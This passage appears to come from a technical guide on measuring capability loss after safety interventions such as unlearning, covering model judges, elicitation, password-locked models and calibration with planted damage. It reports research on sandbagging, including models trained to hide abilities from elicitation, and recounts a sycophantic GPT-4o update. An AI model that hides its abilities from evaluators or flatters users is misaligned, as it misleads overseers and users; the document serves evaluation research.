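The planted errors used in the human comparison can also test a model judge. Researchers can give the judge 400 pairs of good answers, after inserting a realistic mistake into one answer in each of 20 pairs, and count how many of the 20 flawed answers it marks as losses. If it catches 18, its verdict of no damage is some evidence that the intervention didn't add mistakes of that kind. If it catches only five, it would miss most of a real loss. The paired answers should also differ in other ways, because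 an error is much easier to spot when the rest of the text is identical.

Human ratings can also correct a judge's bias. Suppose the judge compares 5,000 pairs and people rate a random 400 of them. Survey statisticians use what they call a difference estimator:

$$\widehat{WR} = \bar{J}_{5000} + \left(\bar{H}_{400} - \bar{J}_{400}\right)$$

J is the modified model's win rate according to the judge, and H is its win rate according to human raters. If J is 49% overall and 50% on the 400 pairs that both rated, and H is 46% on those same pairs, the corrected win rate is 49% + (46% − 50%) = 45%.

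The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the raters agree. With no ties, the 400 human ratings alone have a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding the 5,000 judged pairs lowers it to about 2.3 if the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, and to about 1.7 if it disagrees on 10%. Thousands of automatic verdicts therefore add little precision unless the judge agrees with people very closely. They are still useful for finding the worst answers and for covering subjects with few human ratings.

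### When testers and users notice first

According to FXStreet (2025), OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later because it made the model excessively agreeable. The update had passed the kinds of test described above. OpenAI said that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

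No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and the hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged it. More ratings of the same kind might not have helped, because if people enjoy being agreed with, a larger test of user preferences would only have strengthened the evidence for the update. An expert who checks whether the model is right to agree is measuring correctness rather than preference, so the two results belong in separate columns.

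When testers feel uneasy about an update, a sensible response is to delay the release and write a test for their worry. For example, developers could give the old and new models several hundred prompts in which the user states a false belief, and count how often each model agrees. Testers' impressions alone should not be enough to reject an update, because nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about one that proves harmless. This case is famous because the testers turned out to be right, and even here their worries were vague and mostly about tone.

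In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude, a decline unrelated to any change in a model's training. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how the decline at first looked like normal variation but came from three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and deployed fixes by September 12.

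Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the company's explanation, quoted in Simon Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. The faults were also intermittent, which makes them hard to detect in an average score. If a fault affects 2% of answers and the model recovers from half of them, accuracy falls by one percentage point, which a 500-question test would usually miss. Users send far more requests than any benchmark contains, so some will run into the fault repeatedly.

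The same could happen after a safety intervention. If a modified model makes more mistakes but corrects most of them, its final scores may barely change while its work becomes slower and less reliable. Recording steps, retries and tokens for each task would reveal some of this damage. User reports help too, but people complain about every model, so developers need to know the usual rate of complaints before they can recognise a rise. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, which made the reports harder to investigate. Recruiting testers who agree in advance to share their conversations avoids that problem.

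In a similar episode in 2026, users complained for a month about Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. According to ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a blog post about the company's account, the complaints had three causes, one of which was a line in the system prompt that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. If that means three percentage points and 10% of answers flip, a paired test would need about 870 questions to detect the drop reliably. That is a modest number for a company of Anthropic's size, so there is a good case for rerunning capability tests after every change to a prompt as well as to the weights.

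## Using elicitation to tell lost capability from hidden capability

A benchmark score or human rating measures what a model does under one prompt, so a drop in either doesn't show whether an ability is lost or only hidden. A model that has lost the ability to solve organic chemistry problems needs retraining, while one that can still solve them but now answers in a single line may only need a different instruction.

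A model can also lose capability without its score changing. Suppose the original and modified models both solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems when told to answer immediately. When allowed to reason first, the original solves 80% and the modified model 68%. A test that used only the first prompt would find no damage, even though the modified model's best score is 12 points lower.

Elicitation is prompting, sampling or training meant to bring out a model's best performance. Safety researchers use it mainly to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports gains comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If the models with and without a safety intervention get different amounts of elicitation, the difference in their scores may reflect the researcher's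 effort more than the intervention.

### Equal effort for both models

A fair procedure gives both models the same amount of help, one kind at a time:

1. Split the questions into a development set and a test set. Make every choice on the development set, and keep the test set for the final scores.
2. Try the same list of prompts on each model, and let each model keep the prompt that suits it best.
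3. Add worked examples from the development set, the same number for each model.
4. Sample several answers to each question and take the most common one.
5. Fine-tune a copy of each model lightly on harmless tasks, with the same data, the same number of updates and the same search over learning rates.
6. Report both scores after every step.

Equal effort can involve different prompts for each model. Safety fine-tuning may have changed which instructions a model responds to, so testing both models with the prompt that works best for the original could make a hidden ability look lost. The opposite mistake is probably more tempting, because a developer who hopes to find no damage may keep adjusting the prompt for the modified model and leave the original with its first one.

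For programs and other answers that software can check, the researcher can also count a question as solved if any of the samples is right. This doesn't work for multiple choice, because a model that guesses at random among four options would score about 90% with eight samples per question.

In its guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls a failure spurious if a small change removes it on almost any task, as with refusals, badly formatted answers and software bugs. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a real failure, because there is no obvious fix. METR also describes trade-offs, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of tokens, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. It advises repairing all spurious failures, even those that first appear on the test set, and leaving real ones alone once testing has begun.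 METR calls these recommendations informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment.

When measuring capability damage, it makes sense to count the repairs as well as make them. If the modified model needed 70 repairs and the original needed five, users will run into most of those failures, because they don't have an evaluator to repair them.

### From a gap of 12 points to a gap of 2

Suppose a researcher runs the procedure on 500 test questions and gets these invented scores:

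| Elicitation so far | Original | Modified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| Best prompt | 62% | 55% | 7 |
| Worked examples | 63% | 58% | 5 |
| Most common of several answers | 64% | 60% | 4 |
| Light fine-tuning | 64% | 62% | 2 |

The original model's score rises from 60% to 64% and the modified model's from 48% to 62%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2. If the training only revealed what was already there, about ten of the 12 points were hidden and no more than a few were lost. Prompts and examples, which any user could try, recovered seven of the ten. Recovering the last two required access to the weights.

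The remaining two-point gap is uncertain. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, its standard error is 1.4 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.8-point gain to a 4.8-point loss. Reliably detecting a true two-point loss would take about 1,960 questions.

An easy test can also close the gap artificially. If elicitation takes the original model from 95% to 98% and the modified model from 83% to 97%, the test may have too few hard questions to show a remaining difference. It needs enough of them that both models score well below 100% even after elicitation.

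### When training teaches the answer

The main difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal it. If the modified model had lost the chemistry knowledge behind the 12-point gap, and the fine-tuning data contained that knowledge, training would close the gap just as it would if the knowledge were only hidden. The researcher would then report a lost ability as a hidden one.

A prompt can also give a model an ability instead of eliciting one it already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with translation from French. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is fair elicitation, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't, because the dictionary supplies much of the ability.

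The choice of training method doesn't settle whether training elicited a capability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour it already had.

How quickly a model learns is a better clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much usable information the training put into the model:

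$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training answer just before training on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new questions. Suppose the loss starts at 1.4 nats and ends at 0.4 over 100 training examples. If it drops to 0.4 after five examples, the sum is about 5 nats. If it falls steadily over all 100, the sum is about 50. Final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the model with the 5-nat sum probably had most of the ability before training.

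There is no known cut-off between lost and hidden capability, and Donoway and colleagues work with simplified models. In one, a single example can sometimes teach an entire rule, so fast learning doesn't prove that the capability was hidden. In another, early progress may come from learning the answer format, which would raise almost any model's score.

### Controls for teaching

Three controls make it less likely that fine-tuning taught the ability instead of revealing it. The training set should be small, the test should cover types of question that the training left out, and a model that never had the ability should get the same training. In the invented example, suppose this third model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 31% after. The training evidently teaches very little, so the modified model's gain probably came from hidden ability. If the third model rises to 55%, the modified model's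 gain is almost no evidence of hidden ability.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a careful version of these controls. They collected facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After applying unlearning to all of these facts, they retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. Any improvement on the untrained facts must therefore come from information that was still in the weights.

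They gave the original model the same retraining and divided one score by the other:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts learned in the model's main training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, provided that unlearning had left performance on other tasks mostly intact. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, random guessing gives a rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% still means recovering about 83% of the accuracy above chance.

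Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays to test a model that never had the knowledge. After retraining, a model that had not seen the birthdays reached at best 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they taught a model the birthdays and then applied three unlearning methods, two of the methods left a recovery rate below 35%. A model that knew the birthdays should score close to 100%, so this is roughly where a model that never learned them would end up. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a late round of fine-tuning are easier to remove. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which add invented facts in this way, may therefore make unlearning look more permanent than it is for ordinary knowledge.

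These experiments measured intended loss, but the same design can measure capability damage equally well. A researcher would retrain both models on half of a set of harmless facts close to the forgotten subject, then test them on the other half. The design works less well for skills such as programming, because programming problems share so many methods that practice on one half is bound to teach something about the other.

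The ideal comparison for unlearning is a model trained from the start without the forget set, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for judging unlearned models against one. Retraining a large model is too expensive for most researchers, so they have to use invented facts or a weaker model instead.

Comparisons of how well different texts restore forgotten material also need to control for the amount of training. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, re-examined a benchmark finding that harmless text restores forgotten material best when it covers the same subject. The datasets differed in size, so a single pass through each meant different numbers of updates, and recovery rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and took the best result from any point in training, most of the advantage of same-subject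 text disappeared.

In tests with TOFU's invented authors, training data that shared the format of the forgotten questions restored more of the lost performance than data about the same authors. This suggests that unlearning partly suppresses a way of answering, which is a reason to include several question formats in the test. The stopping point for training should also be chosen on the development set, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

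### Password-locked models

Deeb and Roger's controls make it unlikely that a gain came from teaching the model, but they don't show whether elicitation finds everything a model can do. To test that, researchers have to hide an ability themselves and measure how much of it elicitation recovers.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the standard design, the password-locked model. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The model's score with the password measures its true ability, and this score is the target for elicitation without the password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, MMLU questions, explaining faults in code, and a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence.

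Supervised fine-tuning worked best. On tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One sample program can't teach a model to program, so this is convincing evidence that fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. This is a reason to elicit with written answers where possible, especially when the training set needs to be small.

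The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model after fine-tuning but often scored well below its own result with the password. A developer who fine-tunes on mediocre answers could easily mistake this shortfall for capability damage.

Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the locked model for correct answers. This recovered most of its hidden ability in programming and code criticism but worked less well in mathematics, where the model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. A modified model that scores close to zero has the same problem, so if reinforcement learning alone fails to recover a capability, that is weak evidence that the capability is lost.

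Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password. But in the toy task, models that learned to hide the ability during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it through later fine-tuning. A password is a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that other causes of hidden ability may be more complicated.

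Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The layers that had learned the birthdays didn't change during the suppression, so the knowledge must still have been there. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%, close to the 82% the model scored on the birthdays it was supposed to keep.

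### "The Elicitation Game" and later tests

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on models with planted abilities. Some models had only a password lock, while others also had circuit-breaking, a kind of training that redirects a model's activations when it starts on the hidden task. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, while steering by adding a vector failed. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

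Le and colleagues then showed that a different kind of steering can succeed. It sets one component of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly, where ordinary steering just adds a fixed amount. They report the share of the hidden ability that returns:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{elicited score} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

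On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share recovered was between 94% and 101% for school science questions, about the same as for fine-tuning. On three locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it was 99%, 94% and 44%. The method couldn't restore coherent text in a circuit-broken model, so near-perfect recovery on password-locked models doesn't guarantee success when a capability is hidden in another way.

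This method would be hard to use for checking a safety intervention anyway, because there is no password that produces honest answers for comparison. The original model's activations might be used instead, but they may no longer correspond to those of the modified model. Fine-tuning remains the practical choice, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes it as a strong method and the most widely adopted one.

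The most useful recent results for measuring damage come from Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They asked models to find bugs in C and C++ code. The original is a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a much smaller Qwen model serves as one that mostly lacks the ability. The table shows the share of 51 hard test bugs that each model reported:

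| Elicitation | Original | Password-locked | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 71.2% | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| One worked example | 81.0% | 13.7% | 28.1% |
| Ten rounds of questions | 76.5% | 39.2% | 19.6% |
| Training on unrelated chat | 32.0% | 31.4% | 9.2% |
| Training on the small model's bug reports | 23.5% | 61.4% | 11.1% |

Training on unrelated chat cut the original model's score from 71.2% to less than half that, probably because the small model had written the chat replies. The locked model reached 31.4% after the same training. It seems to have recovered less than half of its ability when compared with the untouched original, but it has fully recovered relative to the original after equal training. A researcher who made only the first comparison would blame the lock for damage that the elicitation had done.

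A prompt can raise a score by including information about the answers. One worked example raised the small model's score from 7.8% to 28.1%, and some of the original model's ten-point gain may have the same cause.

Elicitation still missed much of the locked model's ability. The locked model's best score was 61.4%, about 20 points below the original's best of 81.0%, although the lock was designed to leave the underlying ability intact. An elicited score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and a gap that remains after elicitation is only an estimate of the loss.

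Finke and colleagues also trained a model to withhold the hard bugs in a way that was much harder to reverse. None of their standard methods got it to report more than 7.8% of them, yet its private reasoning identified the bugs about as often as the original model's did. Much longer training on unrelated chat raised its score to 40%. Ordinary safety training doesn't aim for such resistance, but some methods deliberately make a model hard to retrain. After those methods, failed elicitation is weak evidence that an ability is gone.

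*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) raises the reverse concern that abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. A good recovery rate on a locked model therefore shows that the procedure can work but does not guarantee that it will work on every modified model.

Trying an evaluation on a password-locked model, as METR suggests, is still a worthwhile check. A researcher could lock the original model on the benchmark where the safety intervention seems to have done damage, then run the same elicitation procedure on the locked and modified models. If the procedure recovers 90% of the locked ability but none of the modified model's missing 12 points, lost capability becomes a more likely explanation. If it recovers only 20% of the locked ability, it is too weak to distinguish lost capability from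 hidden capability.

### When retraining restores a collapsed model

Standard metrics can make a model look ruined when most of its ability is still there. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, unlearned sets of text from the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, up to 100 sets in a row, and then briefly retrained it. The table shows accuracy at predicting tokens in the retain set, text that the model was supposed to handle as before. Every run had 100 removals, and the faster runs used a learning rate six times higher:

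| Unlearning method | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, slower | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Random labels, slower | 65.5% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| NPO, slower | 65.5% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, faster | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Random labels, faster | 65.5% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| NPO, faster | 65.5% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

After unlearning with random labels, the slower run scored 0.4% and the faster one 0.0%. Retraining restored the first model almost completely and the second hardly at all, a difference that couldn't be seen from the two scores. Xu and colleagues found that the activations had kept most of their original structure when performance came back, but that the structure had changed across many layers when it didn't.

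What the models newly learned during retraining can't explain much of the recovery, even though the retraining data in some runs came from the forget set or the retain set. Learning from nothing to predict 65% of the tokens in scientific abstracts and computer code takes a huge amount of training, and this retraining was brief. The faster runs also act as an accidental control, since retraining barely helped those models. The control is imperfect because a badly broken model may be harder to teach than an untrained one.

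Written mathematics followed the same pattern. Six removals by gradient ascent reduced Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero, and retraining restored it to 77.8%. After 100 removals at the same learning rate, the score stayed at zero.

The original model needs elicitation too, because if its baseline score understates its ability, a large loss of ability could look like an improvement. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 9.0% to 24.1% after six removals with NPO. The original could probably already solve many of those problems but gave answers that the scoring missed. Unlearning probably changed how the model answered, since unlearning mathematical text is unlikely to have made it better at mathematics.

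A developer who finds hidden damage may want to repair it with brief retraining, but this can undo the safety intervention. In the slower gradient ascent run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then rose to 80.0% after retraining. Researchers who use fine-tuning for elicitation should therefore do it on a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards. If the developer releases a retrained model, its safety and capabilities both need testing again because it is a different model.

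## How to run the whole test, with a worked example

Elicitation is far too expensive to run on every version of a model. It makes more sense to run cheap tests on every version and expensive ones on the few that pass, as long as the developer uses the cheap tests only to reject models. In the study of ways to make models cheaper to run, Kaplan found that simple proxies based on token agreement and answer length accepted 37% of the answers that a model judge had rated unacceptable.

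### The order of tests

| Stage | Tests | Result that ends the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has the model collapsed? | Perplexity, embedding similarity, share of empty or repetitive answers | Far more ruined answers than the original model gives: reject |
| 2. How much has changed? | Answer flips, token divergence | A net loss of correct answers that is clearly above the margin: reject |
| 3. Where is the damage? | Open questions on adjacent subjects, long tasks, harmless requests | A loss clearly above the margin: reject, or go on to find the cause. Every loss clearly below it: accept for the abilities tested |
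| 4. How bad is it, and is the ability lost or hidden? | Blinded human ratings, elicitation | A final verdict on whatever stage 3 left in doubt |

The first stage needs a threshold that the developer sets in advance. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) called a steered model healthy if at most 20% of its answers were empty, nearly empty or stuck in a loop, and crashed if at least 80% were. By that rule, Mistral 7B was healthy at steering strengths up to 2.5 and had crashed by 6, but these strengths differed between models. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) raised the steering strength step by step and looked for the highest one at which at least 75% of the text stayed coherent and the vector still had its intended effect. Both thresholds suit experiments that need a strong effect, but they are much too loose for a model that people will use, because it could break down in one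 answer out of five and still pass. A developer could instead reject any version whose share of broken answers exceeds the original's by one or two percentage points.

Perplexity alone won't do for this stage, because repetitive text lowers it.

The second stage rarely ends the test, because the number of changed tokens doesn't show how much the changes matter. In an earlier experiment that Kaplan describes, a model was almost equally confident about its digits and its punctuation, but swapping in a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome at 23.3% of the digits and only 3.3% of the punctuation marks. This stage is mainly useful for picking out answers to read, and those answers suggest subjects for the open questions.

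The third stage is the earliest at which a model can pass. Passing requires enough questions to rule out a loss as large as the margin on every subject the developer named in advance. A developer can also stop here and skip elicitation if they would reject the loss whether the ability was gone or only hidden.

### Planting damage of known size

A pass means little unless the test could have failed. To find out what a metric can detect, a researcher can damage the original model on purpose:

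1. Choose a kind of damage and a series of doses, starting from zero.
2. At each dose, measure the true loss with the best test available, such as several hundred open questions with checkable answers.
3. Run every cheap metric on the same damaged models.
4. Record the lowest dose at which each metric moves outside the range that repeated runs and neutral training produce, and the true loss at that dose.

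The simplest damage is random noise in the weights, which was also one of the alterations Felicio used to study token flips. If r is the typical size of the weights (their root mean square) and ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution, each weight becomes

$$\theta' = \theta + s\,r\,\varepsilon$$

where s is the dose. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used this kind of noise to test a low-cost probe that predicts a model's benchmark score. At a dose of 0.1 the true score fell by 3.9 points, and at 0.2 it fell by 20.5. Twice the noise did five times the damage, so the doses need to be close together. The probe predicted drops of only 1.2 and 6.0 points, or about 30% of the true loss each time. A researcher who knew this could multiply the probe's predicted drops by three or so, at least for damage that resembles noise.

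Unlearning usually does its damage in particular subjects, so the calibration also needs damage aimed at one ability. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, show one way to do this. They collected 2,000 questions on each of ten abilities and estimated how much each weight θⱼ mattered to each ability:

$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

L is the model's loss on the questions. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, trying doses from 0.001% to 4.096% of the weights in the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately). The smallest dose with a clear effect was 1.024%. When they used this dose to target recall of details from a passage, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote fluently, but its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Applying the same dose to all the weights, including those that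 connect tokens to one another, cut accuracy to 3.7% and made the text repetitive.

Removing weights is an imprecise way to damage a chosen skill. Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered the model's score on GSM8K's mathematics problems by 3.1 points, while removing those for recalling a passage lowered it by 3.8. A researcher who deliberately damages a model's virology ability therefore has to check that virology scores fall more than scores in other subjects. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) uses the same check when it removes the material for one skill from a training set.

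Another way to make graded doses is to start from a model that unlearning has clearly damaged and mix its weights with the original's:

$$\theta_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{damaged}}$$

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, mixed weights like this to bring several unlearned models back to the same level of retained performance before comparing how much they had forgotten. Mixing is useful for calibration because the damage comes from real unlearning. The damage may not be proportional to the unlearned model's share of the mixture, so it still needs to be measured at each dose.

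Several studies show that testing with one kind of damage isn't enough. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) tested ways of spotting flawed examples in robot training data. The method that was best at detecting subtle noise ranked a noisy example as more likely to be flawed than a sound one 97% of the time. For examples with a structural defect, the same method was right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

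Text metrics can fail in the same way. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven kinds of error in medical notes, one at a time. Inventing a normal finding from a physical examination, which could mislead a doctor, lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, by only 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and BERTScore by 0.011. None of the eleven errors lowered either metric by more than 0.030, whereas deleting 15% of the tokens at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081. Model judges that each looked for one kind of error found a median of 95% of the planted errors.

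However, a metric that detects planted errors may still miss subtler damage. The judges that checked for text in the wrong section found only 13% of the misplacements that clinicians had marked themselves, which were often less clear-cut than a single moved sentence. Failure on planted errors is stronger evidence, because a metric that misses them will probably miss real damage too.

Groups of models with known differences can serve the same purpose. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 small Llama models on facts about TOFU's invented authors and 30 others without those facts. A model that had learned the facts got a higher ROUGE score than one that hadn't in only 79% of comparisons. The researchers were testing measures of forgetting, but the same design would work for harmless knowledge.

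You can also apply the graded damage to the text itself, as He and colleagues did. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to distort texts at six levels of severity to check metrics such as BERTScore. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) tested model judges with increasing noise and found that many did not respond to it. These tests take fewer resources because they need no damaged models, but they can't show what kinds of error a damaged model would make.

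Researchers should set the doses without looking at the metric they are testing, or they may pick doses that make it look better than it is. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) damaged models by raising the learning rate and chose the dose from the training loss alone. The model recovered at 8 times the normal rate and collapsed within 25 steps at 25 times, so the study used 15 times the normal rate.

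The same dose can also do different amounts of damage under different settings. Two of Kaplan's shortcuts for faster inference lowered scores on the quality scale by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier runs. They lowered scores by 1.07 and 1.67 points in the main study, which used random sampling and added harder problems.

In the medical-advice experiment, Kaplan also varied the harmful share of the training answers for a small Qwen model. One test of behaviour, rather than ability, measured how often the model declined options that would expand its own resources. When the model reasoned before answering, the test detected no shift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the version trained on 75% harmful answers had shifted by 30 points. The lowest detectable dose therefore applies only to the settings in which the researcher measured it.

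### A worked case

The following case and all its results are invented. A developer has unlearned hazardous virology from a model and wants the model to keep its knowledge of harmless virology. Before testing, the developer sets a margin of one point for MMLU and three points for open questions on harmless virology.

The developer first calibrates the cheap metrics on damaged copies of the original model. The table gives the smallest true loss on the open questions at which each metric detected the damage:

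| Metric | Random noise | Damage aimed at virology |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3 points | 15 points |
| Mean cosine similarity | 6 points | 25 points |
| MMLU accuracy | 2 points | 35 points |

**Stage 1.** The perplexity ratio is 1.01 on a mix of general and virology text, the same as after neutral training for the same number of steps, so there is no sign of collapse. But losing one fact may raise perplexity on a 200-token passage by only about 1.5%, so the model could have lost one fact from each of about two-thirds of the passages.

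Mean cosine similarity to the original model's answers is 0.93, against a noise floor of 0.94. With 400 prompts and a standard error of 0.0075, the gap could easily be due to chance. The developer reads the 20 least similar answers, finds only harmless rewording, and moves the model to the next stage.

**Stage 2.** MMLU accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and 9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. On 14,042 questions, that is about 660 correct answers lost and 604 gained. The paired standard error is about 0.25 points, so the drop is 1.6 standard errors and not significant. The upper limit of the loss is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.25, or 0.8 points, so the result also passes the non-inferiority test at the one-point margin.

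The flip rate doesn't show whether the model got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of one Llama model with almost the same flip rate. One flipped 8.7% of its answers and lost no accuracy, while the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a highly significant drop. Finding out whether the invented model's 0.4-point drop is real would take about 44,000 questions, and the result would still provide little information about virology.

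Looking more closely at the existing results is more useful. On MMLU's 410 questions about virology, college biology and computer security, the model has lost 23 correct answers and gained 15. This 2-point drop has a standard error of 1.5 points, so it is inconclusive. The developer then sorts a large set of ordinary answers by KL divergence and finds that 14 of the top 20 mention viruses or vaccines, which suggests looking at those topics next.

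**Stage 3.** The developer gives both models 400 open questions on harmless virology, written before the unlearning. The original answers 312 correctly (78%) and the modified model 268 (67%). The modified model lost 64 correct answers and gained 20, a net drop of 11 points with a standard error of 2.3. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 6.5 points, is more than twice the margin. The developer could reject the model now, but wants to know whether a better prompt would fix the drop.

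**Stage 4.** Virologists compare 200 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They prefer the modified model's answer 24 times and the original's 56 times, and call the other 120 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the modified model's win rate is 42%, which is 3.6 standard errors below 50%. The virologists attribute 40 of the 56 losses to factual errors, so style or faulty scoring doesn't explain the drop.

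Both models then get the same elicitation, including light fine-tuning. The original rises to 80% and the modified model to 72%, so 8 points of the 11-point gap remain. The same procedure recovered 90% of the hidden ability in a password-locked copy of the original. If the missing virology ability were hidden in a similar way, the gap should have shrunk to about one point.

| Measurement | Result | Verdict on its own |
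|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio | 1.01 | No damage |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.93, floor 0.94 | Answers essentially unchanged |
| MMLU accuracy | Down 0.4 points | No significant loss, and within the margin |
| MMLU answer flips | 9% | Many answers changed, for better or worse |
| Open answers on virology | Down 11 points | Serious damage, lost or hidden |
| Expert ratings on virology | 42% win rate | Worse answers, mostly through factual errors |
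| Open answers after elicitation | Down 8 points | Most of the ability is probably lost |

The modified model fails the test. Its general knowledge score on MMLU stayed within a point of the original, but its virology accuracy in normal use fell by 11 points, and about 8 of those points probably can't be recovered without retraining. The confidence interval for that 8-point loss runs from about 4 to 12 points, entirely above the three-point margin.

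The first three verdicts were correct about broad damage but wrong about the model as a whole, because the calibration had already shown that none of those metrics could detect an 11-point loss confined to virology. The developer could try an earlier checkpoint or add harmless virology to the retain set, and would need fresh questions to test the result.

### What a report should disclose

Kaplan argues that the calibration methods from the study of cheaper inference apply to any change that should preserve a model's quality, including safety filtering. Together with the problems described in earlier sections, they suggest what a reader needs in order to judge a claim of "no capability loss":

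- **The models and settings:** the exact original and modified models, the strength or length of the intervention, the prompts, the temperature, the token limit, and whether reasoning was on.
- **The intended losses and the margins:** what the developer meant to remove, the largest acceptable loss on each main test, and whether the developer set both before seeing any scores.
- **The search:** how many modified versions the developer tried, how the developer chose among them, and whether the final scores come from new questions.
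- **The results for each test:** both models' scores, the number of questions, the answers lost and gained, a confidence interval, and a file with the result for every question.
- **The noise floor and the sham control:** how much the original model differs from itself, and how much neutral training or a random vector changes the scores.
- **The sensitivity of each metric:** the smallest loss it can detect, for both random damage and damage aimed at one subject.
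- **The adjacent subjects:** which ones the developer tested with open questions, who wrote the questions, and whether the writers had seen the modified model's answers.
- **The failed answers:** separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, "I don't know" replies, and malformed or cut-off answers.
- **The judges:** who or what graded the answers, whether human raters knew which model wrote them, how often the graders agreed with one another, and how many planted errors they caught.
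- **The elicitation:** what help each model received, and both scores after every step.
- **The gaps:** the languages, subjects and kinds of long task that nobody tested.
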